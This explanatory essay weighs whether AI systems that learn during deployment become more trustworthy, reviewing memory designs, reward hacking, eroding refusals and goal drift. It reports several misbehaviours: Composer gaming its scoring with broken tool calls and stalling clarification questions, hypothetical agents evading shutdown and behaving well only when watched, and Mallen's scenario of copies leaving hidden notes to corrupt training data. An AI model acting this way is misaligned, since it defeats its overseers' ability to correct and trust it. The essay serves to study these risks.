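# Do AI systems that learn from their own experience become more trustworthy? The arguments and the record of deployed learning systems

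## What it means for a deployed AI system to learn, and to deserve trust

Learning in use is any lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that comes from the system's own operation. Researchers also call it online learning or continual learning. The change can be small, as when a chatbot saves a note of its user's allergies, or larger, as when a pricing program revises its own rule after each day's sales. A frozen system keeps the same weights (the numbers inside a neural network), memory and instructions until its developer releases a new version.

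People disagree about whether learning in use makes an AI system more trustworthy. One reason to expect that it does is the comparison with human workers. Most people get better at a job by doing it, and employers give more responsibility to staff with long records. But staff also pick up bad habits, and a buyer may learn little about next month's version of a program from an earlier version's record. Much of the disagreement is about what changes when a system learns and what "trustworthy" means.

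Many of these systems are agents. An agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that uses tools such as a web browser or a company's refund system to act over many steps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, counts a stored record as part of learning only if the agent later reuses it. An agent that logs every session but never consults the log is effectively frozen. The paper also cautions that storing and reusing experience shows only that an agent can adapt, so the updated agent must be tested to find out whether it got better.

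### Where an agent keeps what it learns

**Model weights.** A language model's weights set how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. To update them from use, developers turn records of past sessions into examples or scores, calculate how to change the weights so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely, and deploy the new weights. The update can affect everything the model does, including tasks nobody had in mind. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which compares the places where an agent can store experience, notes that once training has spread an experience across the weights, developers struggle to determine how far its effects extend, trace it to a source or delete it. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but this also removes everything useful the model learned in the update. Some developers instead leave the original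 weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights on top, a method called low-rank adaptation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

Weight updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or habits when developers train a network on new material. Suppose a company retrains its support model on three months of billing questions. The model gets better at billing but worse at the password resets it used to handle, because the new training changed weights that the old skill depended on. Transformer reports that researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that large language models still have the problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites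 work in which further rounds of training weakened a model's reasoning and reading comprehension as well as its knowledge of particular fields. Further training can presumably weaken a habit of caution too.

**Written memory** stores lessons as text notes outside the model. The surrounding software looks up notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An update is a new or edited note, so in principle anyone can read, correct or delete it.

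ChatGPT's newer memory goes stale less easily than the original, but users can no longer read all of it as a plain list. The original memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, usually written when a user asked for one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system launched in June 2026, in which a background process combines material from many conversations and revises it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Users now review a summary of this memory. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. A user who wants a fact gone has to remove the memory, the original chat and any other file or connected app that contains it.

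Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a similar process, also called "dreaming". It reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and methods that worked, and rewrites the agents' memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The process can read up to 100 past sessions and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, so a bad rewrite is fairly easy to reverse.

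Written notes avoid catastrophic forgetting because the model's weights don't change, but they can still fail. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent must choose what to keep before it knows what later tasks will need. An old note can also remain in the store but rank below newer notes in searches, so that the model never sees it again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Some research systems store memories as a model's internal numerical states instead of as text, which removes most of the advantage in readability.

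A **skill library** is a collection of written procedures that an agent saves from past tasks and reuses later. For example, an agent following a refund skill might look up the order, check the carrier's delivery date, and issue a refund if the parcel came more than five days late. Many systems keep each skill as a text file. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that add, merge or discard these files as feedback comes in. More careful designs keep a revised skill only if it improves results on tasks the developers set aside for testing, and they can roll back a revision that fails. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps every past version of a skill and links each task record to the versions the agent used, so someone investigating a bad outcome can find the instruction behind it. A single skill is easy to check, but a library of several hundred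 is harder because any few of them may combine in one task.

**Tools.** An agent can also gain new tools, which are programs it can call. *RemoteEvolver* (2026) describes an agent for analysing satellite images that acquires tools during a task. If the task succeeds, the agent writes the full procedure for using the new tool into a skill, and it can later deactivate skills so that it no longer considers them when planning. A programmer can usually read a tool's code and remove the tool, but removing it does not undo what it has already done, such as sending emails. Likewise, after any other kind of update, restoring an earlier version of the agent does not reverse what the later version did.

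The **workflow** is the order in which the surrounding software does things: when the model plans, what checks its output, and when a person has to approve. *FlowEvo* (2026) turns workflows that have passed a check into small programs, which the agent can later run directly or use as a guide, while the underlying model stays the same. Because each program is a separate item with its own history, developers can trace a gain or a failure to it. Workflow changes still need close review, because a shorter route to the same result may skip the approval step.

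### How often a system changes, and after what test

Traditionally, a developer gathers data for months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. That data can include experience from use. OpenAI, for example, may train on chats from personal accounts whose owners leave a certain setting on, but any effect appears only in a later model because the weights don't change between releases. A system that learns continuously can use new experience without waiting for a release. A note that an agent saves at 10:00 can affect its answer at 10:05, often with no test in between.

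How often a system is updated is separate from whether its updates are tested, though. A gated update, a change that takes effect only after passing a test against the current version, can happen once a year or several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how, in March 2026, the coding company Cursor was retraining the weights of its Composer model on live users' responses and shipping a new version as often as every five hours, after running each candidate through a set of tests. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform on which businesses build agents, supports a similar but slower loop. According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026), customers measure an agent's quality, safety, speed and cost, have experts comment on records of its work, test a change, and treat each improved version as the baseline for the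 next.

In late 2026 the weights of most products stay fixed between releases, while memories and skills accumulate around them. Cursor was an exception. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from a company that works on AI memory, calls notes, wikis and skill files the main way today's agents build up knowledge. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. Transformer argues that this is good for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would gradually wear away its original training. So when a product "learns" today, usually the same model is working from a different set of notes. The company may have tested that model at length, but never with those notes.

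AI systems that do research on new AI systems are a separate subject, although the vocabulary overlaps. An agent that writes the training code for next year's model improves its successor but may not change at all itself. Many people call that process recursive self-improvement, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the same phrase for an agent that gets better at managing its own memory. We can infer very little about automated AI research from evidence about a support agent's notes, or vice versa.

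### What the system learns from

Every learning system needs a learning signal, the measurement that its updates are meant to improve, such as user approval, profit or energy use. The signal is nearly always a stand-in for what people want, which makes reward hacking possible: the system can score well on the signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Cursor encountered a clear example of reward hacking while training Composer, which works by calling tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues explain that, on a task Composer was likely to fail, a broken call therefore avoided the bad score that an honest attempt risked. Composer learned to produce broken calls on hard tasks, and the engineers fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures. The behaviour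 can be explained without assuming ill will in the model, because the scoring rule favoured it. Reward hacking is one route to misevolution, the name some researchers give to harmful change that arises from a system's own process of improvement.

### Three parts of trustworthiness

A trustworthy system does its task correctly and consistently, including when the task is repeated or conditions change. It also works safely, staying within its permissions and not harming or cheating anyone. And the people who depend on it have good grounds for expecting it to keep doing both. Performance, safe conduct and grounds for confidence often increase together, but not necessarily.

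A hypothetical support agent at an online shop handles 10,000 cases a month. In January it resolves 80% of them and pays improper refunds, which the shop's rules forbid, in 1%. It saves notes on what worked, and by June it resolves 90% and pays improper refunds in 4%. Compared with January, 1,000 more customers a month get their problem resolved, and 300 more get money they had no right to. If every improper refund also counts as a resolved case, cases resolved without one rose from 7,900 to 8,600, a gain of seven percentage points instead of ten. The agent's performance has improved even by that count, but improper refunds are four times as common.

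Suppose the learning signal is the share of customers who close their case without complaining. A refund closes a case quickly whether or not the customer qualifies, so the system would accumulate notes that recommend refunds. This would be reward hacking, even though the system's weights hadn't changed.

The shop tested the agent thoroughly in January, but those results are weaker evidence about the June agent, which uses the same model with five months of new notes. This would be true even if the rate of improper refunds had stayed at 1%. A clean spot check is also weak evidence that the rate is low. If a manager reads 50 random cases a month, the chance of finding no improper refund is about 60% when the true rate is 1% and still about 13% when it is 4%. The shop could learn a good deal more by freezing the June agent and repeating the full test, which would also show that the agent breaks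 the refund rules.

This difficulty is greater when the model's weights change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk at a research conference on lifelong learning, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI models (getting them to behave as intended) assume a single model that does not change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

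Whether the June agent is more trustworthy overall depends on how much harm the errors do. A shop might accept 300 bad refunds of £10 each in exchange for 1,000 more resolved cases, but a hospital pharmacy could not accept 300 wrong prescriptions for the same gain.

Trustworthiness also differs from trust, which is an attitude people have towards a system, sometimes for poor reasons. The customers who received improper refunds probably like the June agent. Satisfaction scores rise, complaints fall, and the manager may therefore stop reading the 50 cases. Trust can also fall without good reason, as when newspapers report one embarrassing refund and staff start to work around an agent whose test results have been improving for months. Approval ratings and the amount of work people hand over both measure trust. They are evidence of trustworthiness only where the people giving the approval can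 notice mistakes, and customers who receive an unexpected refund have little reason to check whether it was a mistake.

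## The view that experience makes systems more trustworthy

The shop's manager could have the agent learn from the improper refunds. When someone found one, the agent would save a note about it and stop making that mistake. People who expect AI systems to become more trustworthy by learning from experience think this can be repeated until few mistakes are left.

One argument for this view comes from the history of other technologies. In a November 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that planes crash much less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux have become much harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of an engineering field that had made its products safe mostly by thinking about safety in advance. Sutskever similarly compared releasing a very capable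 AI to sending out an eager student who learns each job by trial and error.

But in aviation, it is engineers who study a crash and then change the design or order repairs to every plane of that type. The history of aviation therefore supports releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong, which a developer can also do with a frozen AI system. A defender of learning in use has to explain why a system that changes as it runs would do better than a frozen one that its developer fixes.

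### Silver and Sutton's three safety benefits

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents will soon learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, and much less from human writing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, or "reward". These agents' rewards would come from measured results. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, for example, whereas today an expert might rate its advice before anyone has tried it. Most of the paper is about what such agents could achieve, but it ends with three ways in which learning from experience might make them safer.

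**Adapting to change.** A fixed system can become badly suited to a world that has changed. Silver and Sutton say that a learning agent could observe changes such as broken hardware, a pandemic or a sudden advance in technology, and adjust. They think it may matter even more that the agent could recognise when its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. If the shop's parcel carrier changed how it reports delivery dates, a fixed agent would misjudge refunds until the next release, while a learning agent might work out within a day why customers keep disputing its dates.

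Sutton has since given a more general reason to expect fixed systems to become outdated. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview with the two founders of the AI company Oak Lab, Sutton argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it is always a rough approximation. The agent has to keep adjusting that picture to fit whatever part of the world it is in. Javed adds that when people build the simulation a system learns from, an error stays there until a person finds it, whereas an agent that learns its own model of the world can correct the model through use. He compares this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet.

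Much of this is still a plan. Sutton describes Oak Lab's biggest ambition as a mind that keeps changing but stays coherent, "rather than drifting off into crazy land". Javed says that Cursor gets around catastrophic forgetting by combining data from many users into each update. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure lets each weight change at its own speed and keeps adding new, randomly set units to the network. Javed says developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one with them from the start.

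Silver and Sutton also propose that the reward itself should change with experience, so that a bad reward can be corrected. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a single score, which the agent learns to raise. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes how much each measurement counts. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the agent optimises the measurements while the network that sets its reward optimises the user's feedback. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

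Silver and Sutton apply the idea to a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to do it. They argue that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal long before that. Managers already do something similar when they see staff gaming a target and revise it. The shop could stop rewarding its agent for every case closed without a complaint and start subtracting points for refunds that fail an audit. Cursor likewise says that live users expose reward hacking. Silver and Sutton claim only that people can often correct a bad reward this way, and they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

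**Slow experiments.** An agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for results. Silver and Sutton suggest that this may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement, since even a drug designed by AI has to go through trials that take time. The brake is weak for agents that learn in software. One of their own examples, AlphaProof, is a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Where feedback is slow, dangerous mistakes also take longer to discover, which delays the safety benefits of learning from experience.

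Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also mention job losses and call for more research. Having fewer chances to step in is a problem for their proposal about rewards, because a reward that adjusts to human concern helps only if people see what the agent is doing in time to become concerned.

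### What a lasting memory could add

Some people who worry about AI systems learning during use also see benefits in it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) mostly lists risks, but it ends with several ways that an agent with memory could be easier to oversee.

Developers already monitor agents' actions and written reasoning. A memory kept in plain text would also show them what an agent has come to believe over months. A reviewer at the shop who found the note "customers close the case faster if you offer a refund" could delete it before it led to hundreds of bad payments. A commenter on the article suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may be better evidence of its values than what it tells people, because it is harder to fake.

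When an agent handles a new situation badly, developers could also retrain it on that situation immediately. This might work better than the common remedy of adding a line to its standing instructions. According to the article, though, a method that works well for teaching an agent new skills may not work as well for teaching it good behavior.

The third benefit is better self-reports. Suppose an investigator asks an agent why it approved a payment last month. Many of today's agents can't give a well-founded answer, because the software has discarded the reasoning they wrote at the time and perhaps part of the conversation. An agent with a detailed record of its past actions could consult that record. But this helps only if the agent is honest. A dishonest agent with a good memory might give a more convincing false account.

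Reviewers lose most of the first benefit if the agent stores its lessons in its weights. To check the agent's self-reports, investigators also need a record that people can read.

### When fixing failures makes a system more reliable

Behind all these hopes is a simple argument that experience removes failures. It has four premises:

- **Failures recur.** If every mistake were of a new kind, correcting old ones would prevent nothing.
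- **Someone notices them.** A customer who gets an unexpected refund is unlikely to report it.
- **The diagnosis is right.** If the agent misreads a date and then saves a note blaming the carrier, it will misread the next date too.
- **The fix doesn't break something else.** A note telling the agent never to refund without a manager's approval would end improper refunds, but it would also hold up proper ones.

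A small model shows how much each premise matters. Suppose that failure type *i* has probability *pᵢ* of occurring on any one task, and that the system fixes it for good after its first occurrence. The type can still cause trouble on the next task only if it hasn't come up in any of the *n* tasks so far, which has probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding up all the types gives the expected number of failures per task:

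failure rate after *n* tasks = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

Take an agent with 50 common failure types, each with a probability of 0.2% per task, and 1,000 rare types at 0.001% each.

| Tasks completed | Rate from common types | Rate from rare types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.35% | 0.99% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 0.37% | 0.37% |

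The agent improves a great deal at first. After 1,000 tasks it has met about 43 of the 50 common types, but only about 10 of the 1,000 rare ones. It needs about 69,000 tasks to have an even chance of meeting any given rare type.

This is a serious limitation if the rare failures are the expensive ones. Suppose a common failure costs £10 and a rare one £1,000. After 1,000 tasks, the failure rate has fallen by 79%, but the expected cost of failures has fallen by only 9%, from £11 to about £10 per task.

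Pooling experience would help. A company running the same agent for 100 shops, each with 10,000 cases a month, would see a million cases a month and would probably encounter all the rare types in the first month. But Javed, in the Sequoia Capital interview, objects to pooled updates because a user may want to teach their own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the model learns. An agent that learns only from its owner will take much longer to encounter its rare failures.

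In this model, learning in use also prevents failures that would otherwise recur between releases. Over its first 1,000 tasks, the learning agent fails about 53 times, once for each type of failure it encounters. A frozen agent with the same faults fails about 110 times. If the frozen agent's developer then fixes every type that came up, both agents begin the next 1,000 tasks with a failure rate of 2.3%. Learning immediately therefore prevented about 57 failures, but the frozen agent's developer had time to test all the fixes together before releasing them. Learning immediately prevents more failures when conditions change often, because new types of failure keep appearing between releases.

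The model so far assumes that people or software notice every failure and diagnose it correctly. If they do so half the time, the failure rate after 1,000 tasks is 4.7%, and if they do so one time in ten, it is 9.2%. A type of failure that neither can detect never becomes less common.

Fixes that add new faults can undo all the progress. If half of all fixes add a fault as likely as the one they removed, the rate after 1,000 tasks is again 4.7%. If every fix does, the rate stays at 11%. If each fix adds 1.2 such faults on average, the rate climbs to about 16%.

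The harm a fix can do probably has little to do with how rare the original failure was. Suppose one fix in ten adds a new fault that occurs in 0.1% of tasks, so that the average fix adds 0.01%. Fixing a common type of failure is still well worth doing, because it removes 0.2%, but fixing a rare type removes only 0.001%, a tenth of what the average fix adds. Fixing every failure would therefore make a new agent more reliable and an experienced one less reliable, unless someone tested the fixes or saved them for the failures that do serious harm.

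Since the early 1970s, software engineers have used models like this, called software reliability growth models, to estimate how reliable a program will become as they find and remove its bugs. One of the first, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, assumes that every remaining bug is equally likely to cause a failure and that every repair works, so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. In Bev Littlewood's 1981 model, some bugs cause failures more often than others. Users tend to run into those bugs first, so later repairs lower the failure rate less, as in the table. Other versions allow for "imperfect debugging", in which a repair fails or adds a bug.

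These models fit an agent's skill files better than its weights. A programmer who repairs a line of code can usually find the other code that depends on it, and someone who edits a refund skill can at least read the skills that refer to it. Nobody can trace dependencies this way in a retrained network. The models also assume that a fault doesn't react to people looking for it, which is reasonable for a bug in Linux but may not hold for a fault in an AI agent that can plan.

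### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning, thinks that Silver and Sutton's plan for correcting rewards will fail at this point. Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) describes how developers usually get such agents to behave. They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score points by going round in circles without finishing the race. Its developers could respond by rewarding it for passing checkpoints along the course.

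Byrnes calls this a great approach for today and expects it to keep working for a while, but it stops working once an agent is good enough at planning in the real world. If such an agent is pursuing something its developers don't want, it can plan around their habit of switching off misbehaving agents. It might behave well whenever they are watching, while gathering resources or copying itself to computers they don't control. In the failure-fixing model, this would be a failure that nobody notices, and its first occurrence might be irreversible.

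Byrnes argues that an adjustable reward doesn't solve the problem because the agent can game the adjustments too. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's satisfaction, a powerful enough agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Silver suggested in a podcast that an AI could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, though he said the idea needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the AI could score well by changing the signals. Choosing between a hundred different measurements doesn't help if the agent would behave dangerously when maximising any combination of them.

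Trial and error might even hide the problem. If developers caught an agent attempting deception before it was good at it, Byrnes expects they would train away the visible behaviour, assume they had fixed the problem and carry on.

The objection is about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. Byrnes thinks that today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing, so a model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it will keep acting kindly. An agent that learned mostly from rewards would not get its behaviour from people in this way. Byrnes took the same position in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which argues that, without techniques nobody has yet invented, artificial superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it.

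The best reply came from a commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post, who argued that reward hacking may stop agents from becoming that capable. Systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, reached superhuman skill in games whose rules left almost no way to cheat, but most real work offers many ways. Suppose a company has a million AI agents do research, and they learn to write papers that look good but whose results don't hold up. The company's progress would stall until it learned to reward real success, and its methods for doing so might also help it give agents safe goals.

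Byrnes answers that a company can reward real success without making its agent safe. Suppose the company tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses a reward button only after checking that the money is in the bank and nothing has gone wrong. This would train the agent to earn money, but it would also give the agent a reason to seize the button as soon as it could. Byrnes doubts that the method would work for AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, and the person holding the button could easily reward a convincing mistake.

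This answer seems right about failures that don't hurt a company until it is too late. The commenter's argument is stronger for failures that show up in results, since a company has good reason to fix those and will get plenty of practice. The two still disagree mainly about how far that practice would carry over to an agent that deliberately hides its aims.

For systems with less power, the main concern is how much damage one can do before someone corrects it. Suppose the payment software, which the agent can't alter, caps each refund at £50 and allows one refund per case. If the shop audits its roughly 2,300 cases every week, improper refunds can cost it at most about £115,000 between audits, even if the agent is trying to deceive the auditors. The shop can afford to learn from mistakes of that size, provided the audits find them. It couldn't do the same with an agent that had unrestricted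 access to its bank account.

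## The view that learning in use undermines safety

Caps and audits limit how much the shop can lose, but they don't stop the agent's conduct from getting worse. Some AI safety researchers expect learning in use to make it worse by default, even if the agent never schemes against anyone. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and stay within its permissions, then test and release it. With a frozen model, this safety work comes last, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage". If the model keeps learning, what it learns on the job comes after the safety work and may undo it.

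### How a coding assistant could stop refusing

A model's safe habits are patterns in the same weights as its skills. An update changes whichever weights improve the score, and nothing marks the ones behind a refusal for protection. There is no "firewall" between the two, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The article's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, its weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Its refusals could then wear away in steps:

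1. A user asks for code that breaks into a computer system, and CodeBot refuses.
2. The user objects that they are a security professional and need the code for penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system and find its weak points.
3. This is usually true. When CodeBot gives in, the user is satisfied, and the update makes giving in a little more likely. When it holds firm, the user is annoyed, and the update makes refusing a little less likely.
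4. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot needs less and less persuading.
5. Someone who is lying about their job now gets the code too.

Nobody in this story attacks CodeBot. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users who push back are honest professionals and two are criminals. If CodeBot gives in to all of them, all 100 are satisfied and every conversation counts as a success. The victims of the break-ins never talk to CodeBot, so the harm to them never enters the learning signal. More feedback of the same kind would strengthen CodeBot's tendency to give in. CodeBot may also be learning more about break-ins from the professionals it helps.

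CodeBot is imaginary, but *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that users can already wear down the safeguards of real models within one long conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests that developers could build the model with a stable part for safe behaviour and a separate part that learns. They could also log what it learns and test it again whenever it has changed by a set amount from the version they tested. After each update, they might inspect the network to see whether the mechanism that produces refusals is still there. The article concedes that none of these methods is fully developed.

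A simpler remedy is to leave the weights alone and store lessons as editable text, the approach that *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* prefers. But the model still receives its notes in the same input as its instructions, and a note can influence unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money. In tasks where those preferences didn't apply, the agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83% across eight models, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. Neither warnings in the instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem, and a human reviewer would probably see no reason to delete a note such as "this user hates waiting".

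Text may also be too limited for some work. Byrnes argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields of knowledge from notes alone and would have to keep changing its weights. If so, companies will be tempted to allow larger, less readable weight updates to solve their hardest problems.

### Three ways an agent's goals could change

CodeBot loses a habit, but Subramani and Arike worry that learning could also change what an agent is trying to achieve. Their 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways this might happen.

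A developer can remove exercises that reward cheating before release, but a model that keeps learning after release trains on whatever its job involves, which the developer did not choose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The job partly involved helping with deception, so learning to do it better meant learning to help with deception better.

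Cursor's deployed model, Composer, learned bad habits in this way. Besides the broken tool calls, Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the scoring. Composer had become too cautious, the opposite of CodeBot's problem, so learning from users can make a model more cautious or more reckless, depending on the scoring.

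There is no sign that Composer acquired a new goal and pursued it elsewhere. But training on one task sometimes changes how a model behaves on others. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk more about goblins after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. They also cite experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training on one kind of misbehaviour made models misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers ran that training themselves, so it is indirect evidence about learning in use.

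One reply is that a company could repeat character training, which teaches a model the values and personality its developer intends. It could run a short round before releasing each new version, perhaps daily, so that safety training is again the last step. This would help only if the training affected the model's behavior in the situations where it had changed. Training on honesty in conversation, for example, might have no effect on a habit of avoiding difficult edits.

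An agent that thinks about how to reach a goal will sometimes ask whether a step is worth taking, and might then question the goal itself. Suppose a shop tells its agent to satisfy customers and to follow the refund rules. After many disputes in which the two conflict, the agent might decide that the rules exist to keep customers happy, and that any refund that pleases a customer is therefore consistent with the rules' purpose. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they treat keeping promises as one way of increasing welfare. The process can lead people to care about animals, but it can also lead them to justify atrocities.

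Until recently, a chatbot's reflections were lost when the conversation ended. An agent with memory can save a conclusion about refund rules, for example, and act on it for months. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

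The claim that reflection will lead deployed agents to dangerous goals is still conjecture, and the early experiments are mildly reassuring. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a written list of values and moral limits that it could revise after reflecting on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, about a quarter of which were resolutions against deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among their stated values, even in a run of more than 100 rewrites.

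However, both experiments measured what the agents wrote about themselves, and an agent can praise honesty while becoming less honest. Stroganov's models also had no task, so nothing rewarded them for dropping a value.

Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey in the same LessWrong series, found that eight of nine AI safety researchers expected learning agents to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this reflection to change the goals much in the first learning agents able to do most of the world's jobs. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* gives two reasons why the goals might not change much. Agents may question only their methods, or their initial values may be good enough to hold up when questioned. Readable memory would also help, because a reviewer could spot the agent's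 new theory of the refund rules.

**Spread between copies.** A company may run thousands of copies of one agent with a shared memory. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen explains why dangerous values might spread through that memory. A copy that wants to influence the future has a reason to spread its values, because later copies that share its aims can carry them out, whereas a copy that happens to prefer short answers has no particular reason to spread that preference. So if odd values occasionally arise by accident, those that involve seeking influence are more likely to spread.

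In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes how its company treats AI systems. It usually takes no significant action, but occasionally it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. As the notes build up, the concern could grow strong enough for the copies to secretly corrupt the training data of future models. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example.

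Experiments have since shown parts of this process. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six an idea to spread, using instructions they had refined over many rounds to make it catch on. Other agents took up the idea and wrote it into their memory files. Concern for AI welfare spread in five of the six models compared. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread in only three, and the others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted it.

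Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among agents whose weights never changed. Each programming problem had a faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking the rules. When the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated. So a system may not become safer each time someone notices a failure, because other agents can learn from the record how to repeat it.

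Neither experiment shows all of Mallen's process. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted their ideas deliberately, and Vaid's agents copied a method of cheating rather than adopting a lasting goal. Written notes also did little to spread the cheating. When a fresh agent started a new problem with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen an empty record.

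Some defences take little effort. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from one honest agent cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after being warned. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

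A company can also periodically erase the shared memory, though this loses the useful lessons in it. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, one commenter argues that competition among text memories is a weaker force than reinforcement learning, so if training didn't produce power-seeking values, a collection of notes probably won't. The commenter adds that this argument is weaker if the developer worked hard against such values during training and then did nothing after release.

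Subramani and Arike point out that the three processes could combine. An agent might pick up a bad aim from its work, turn that aim into a principle through reflection, and pass the principle on to other copies of itself.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

CodeBot's safety test, like the shop's test in January, covers a system that nobody uses six months later. If an agent learns by keeping notes, evaluators can invent a memory as long as a real one, but they can't easily imitate months of cause and effect, in which a note leads to an action, the action to a complaint, and the complaint to another note.

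Developers can retest a system each time it changes, but this is harder when each customer's agent learns separately. Cursor retests before each release, several times a day if necessary, which is practical because it has one current version to test. If a million customers each have an agent with its own notes, there may be a million new versions a day. An agent that learns from repeated tests may also learn to recognise them and behave well only when tested.

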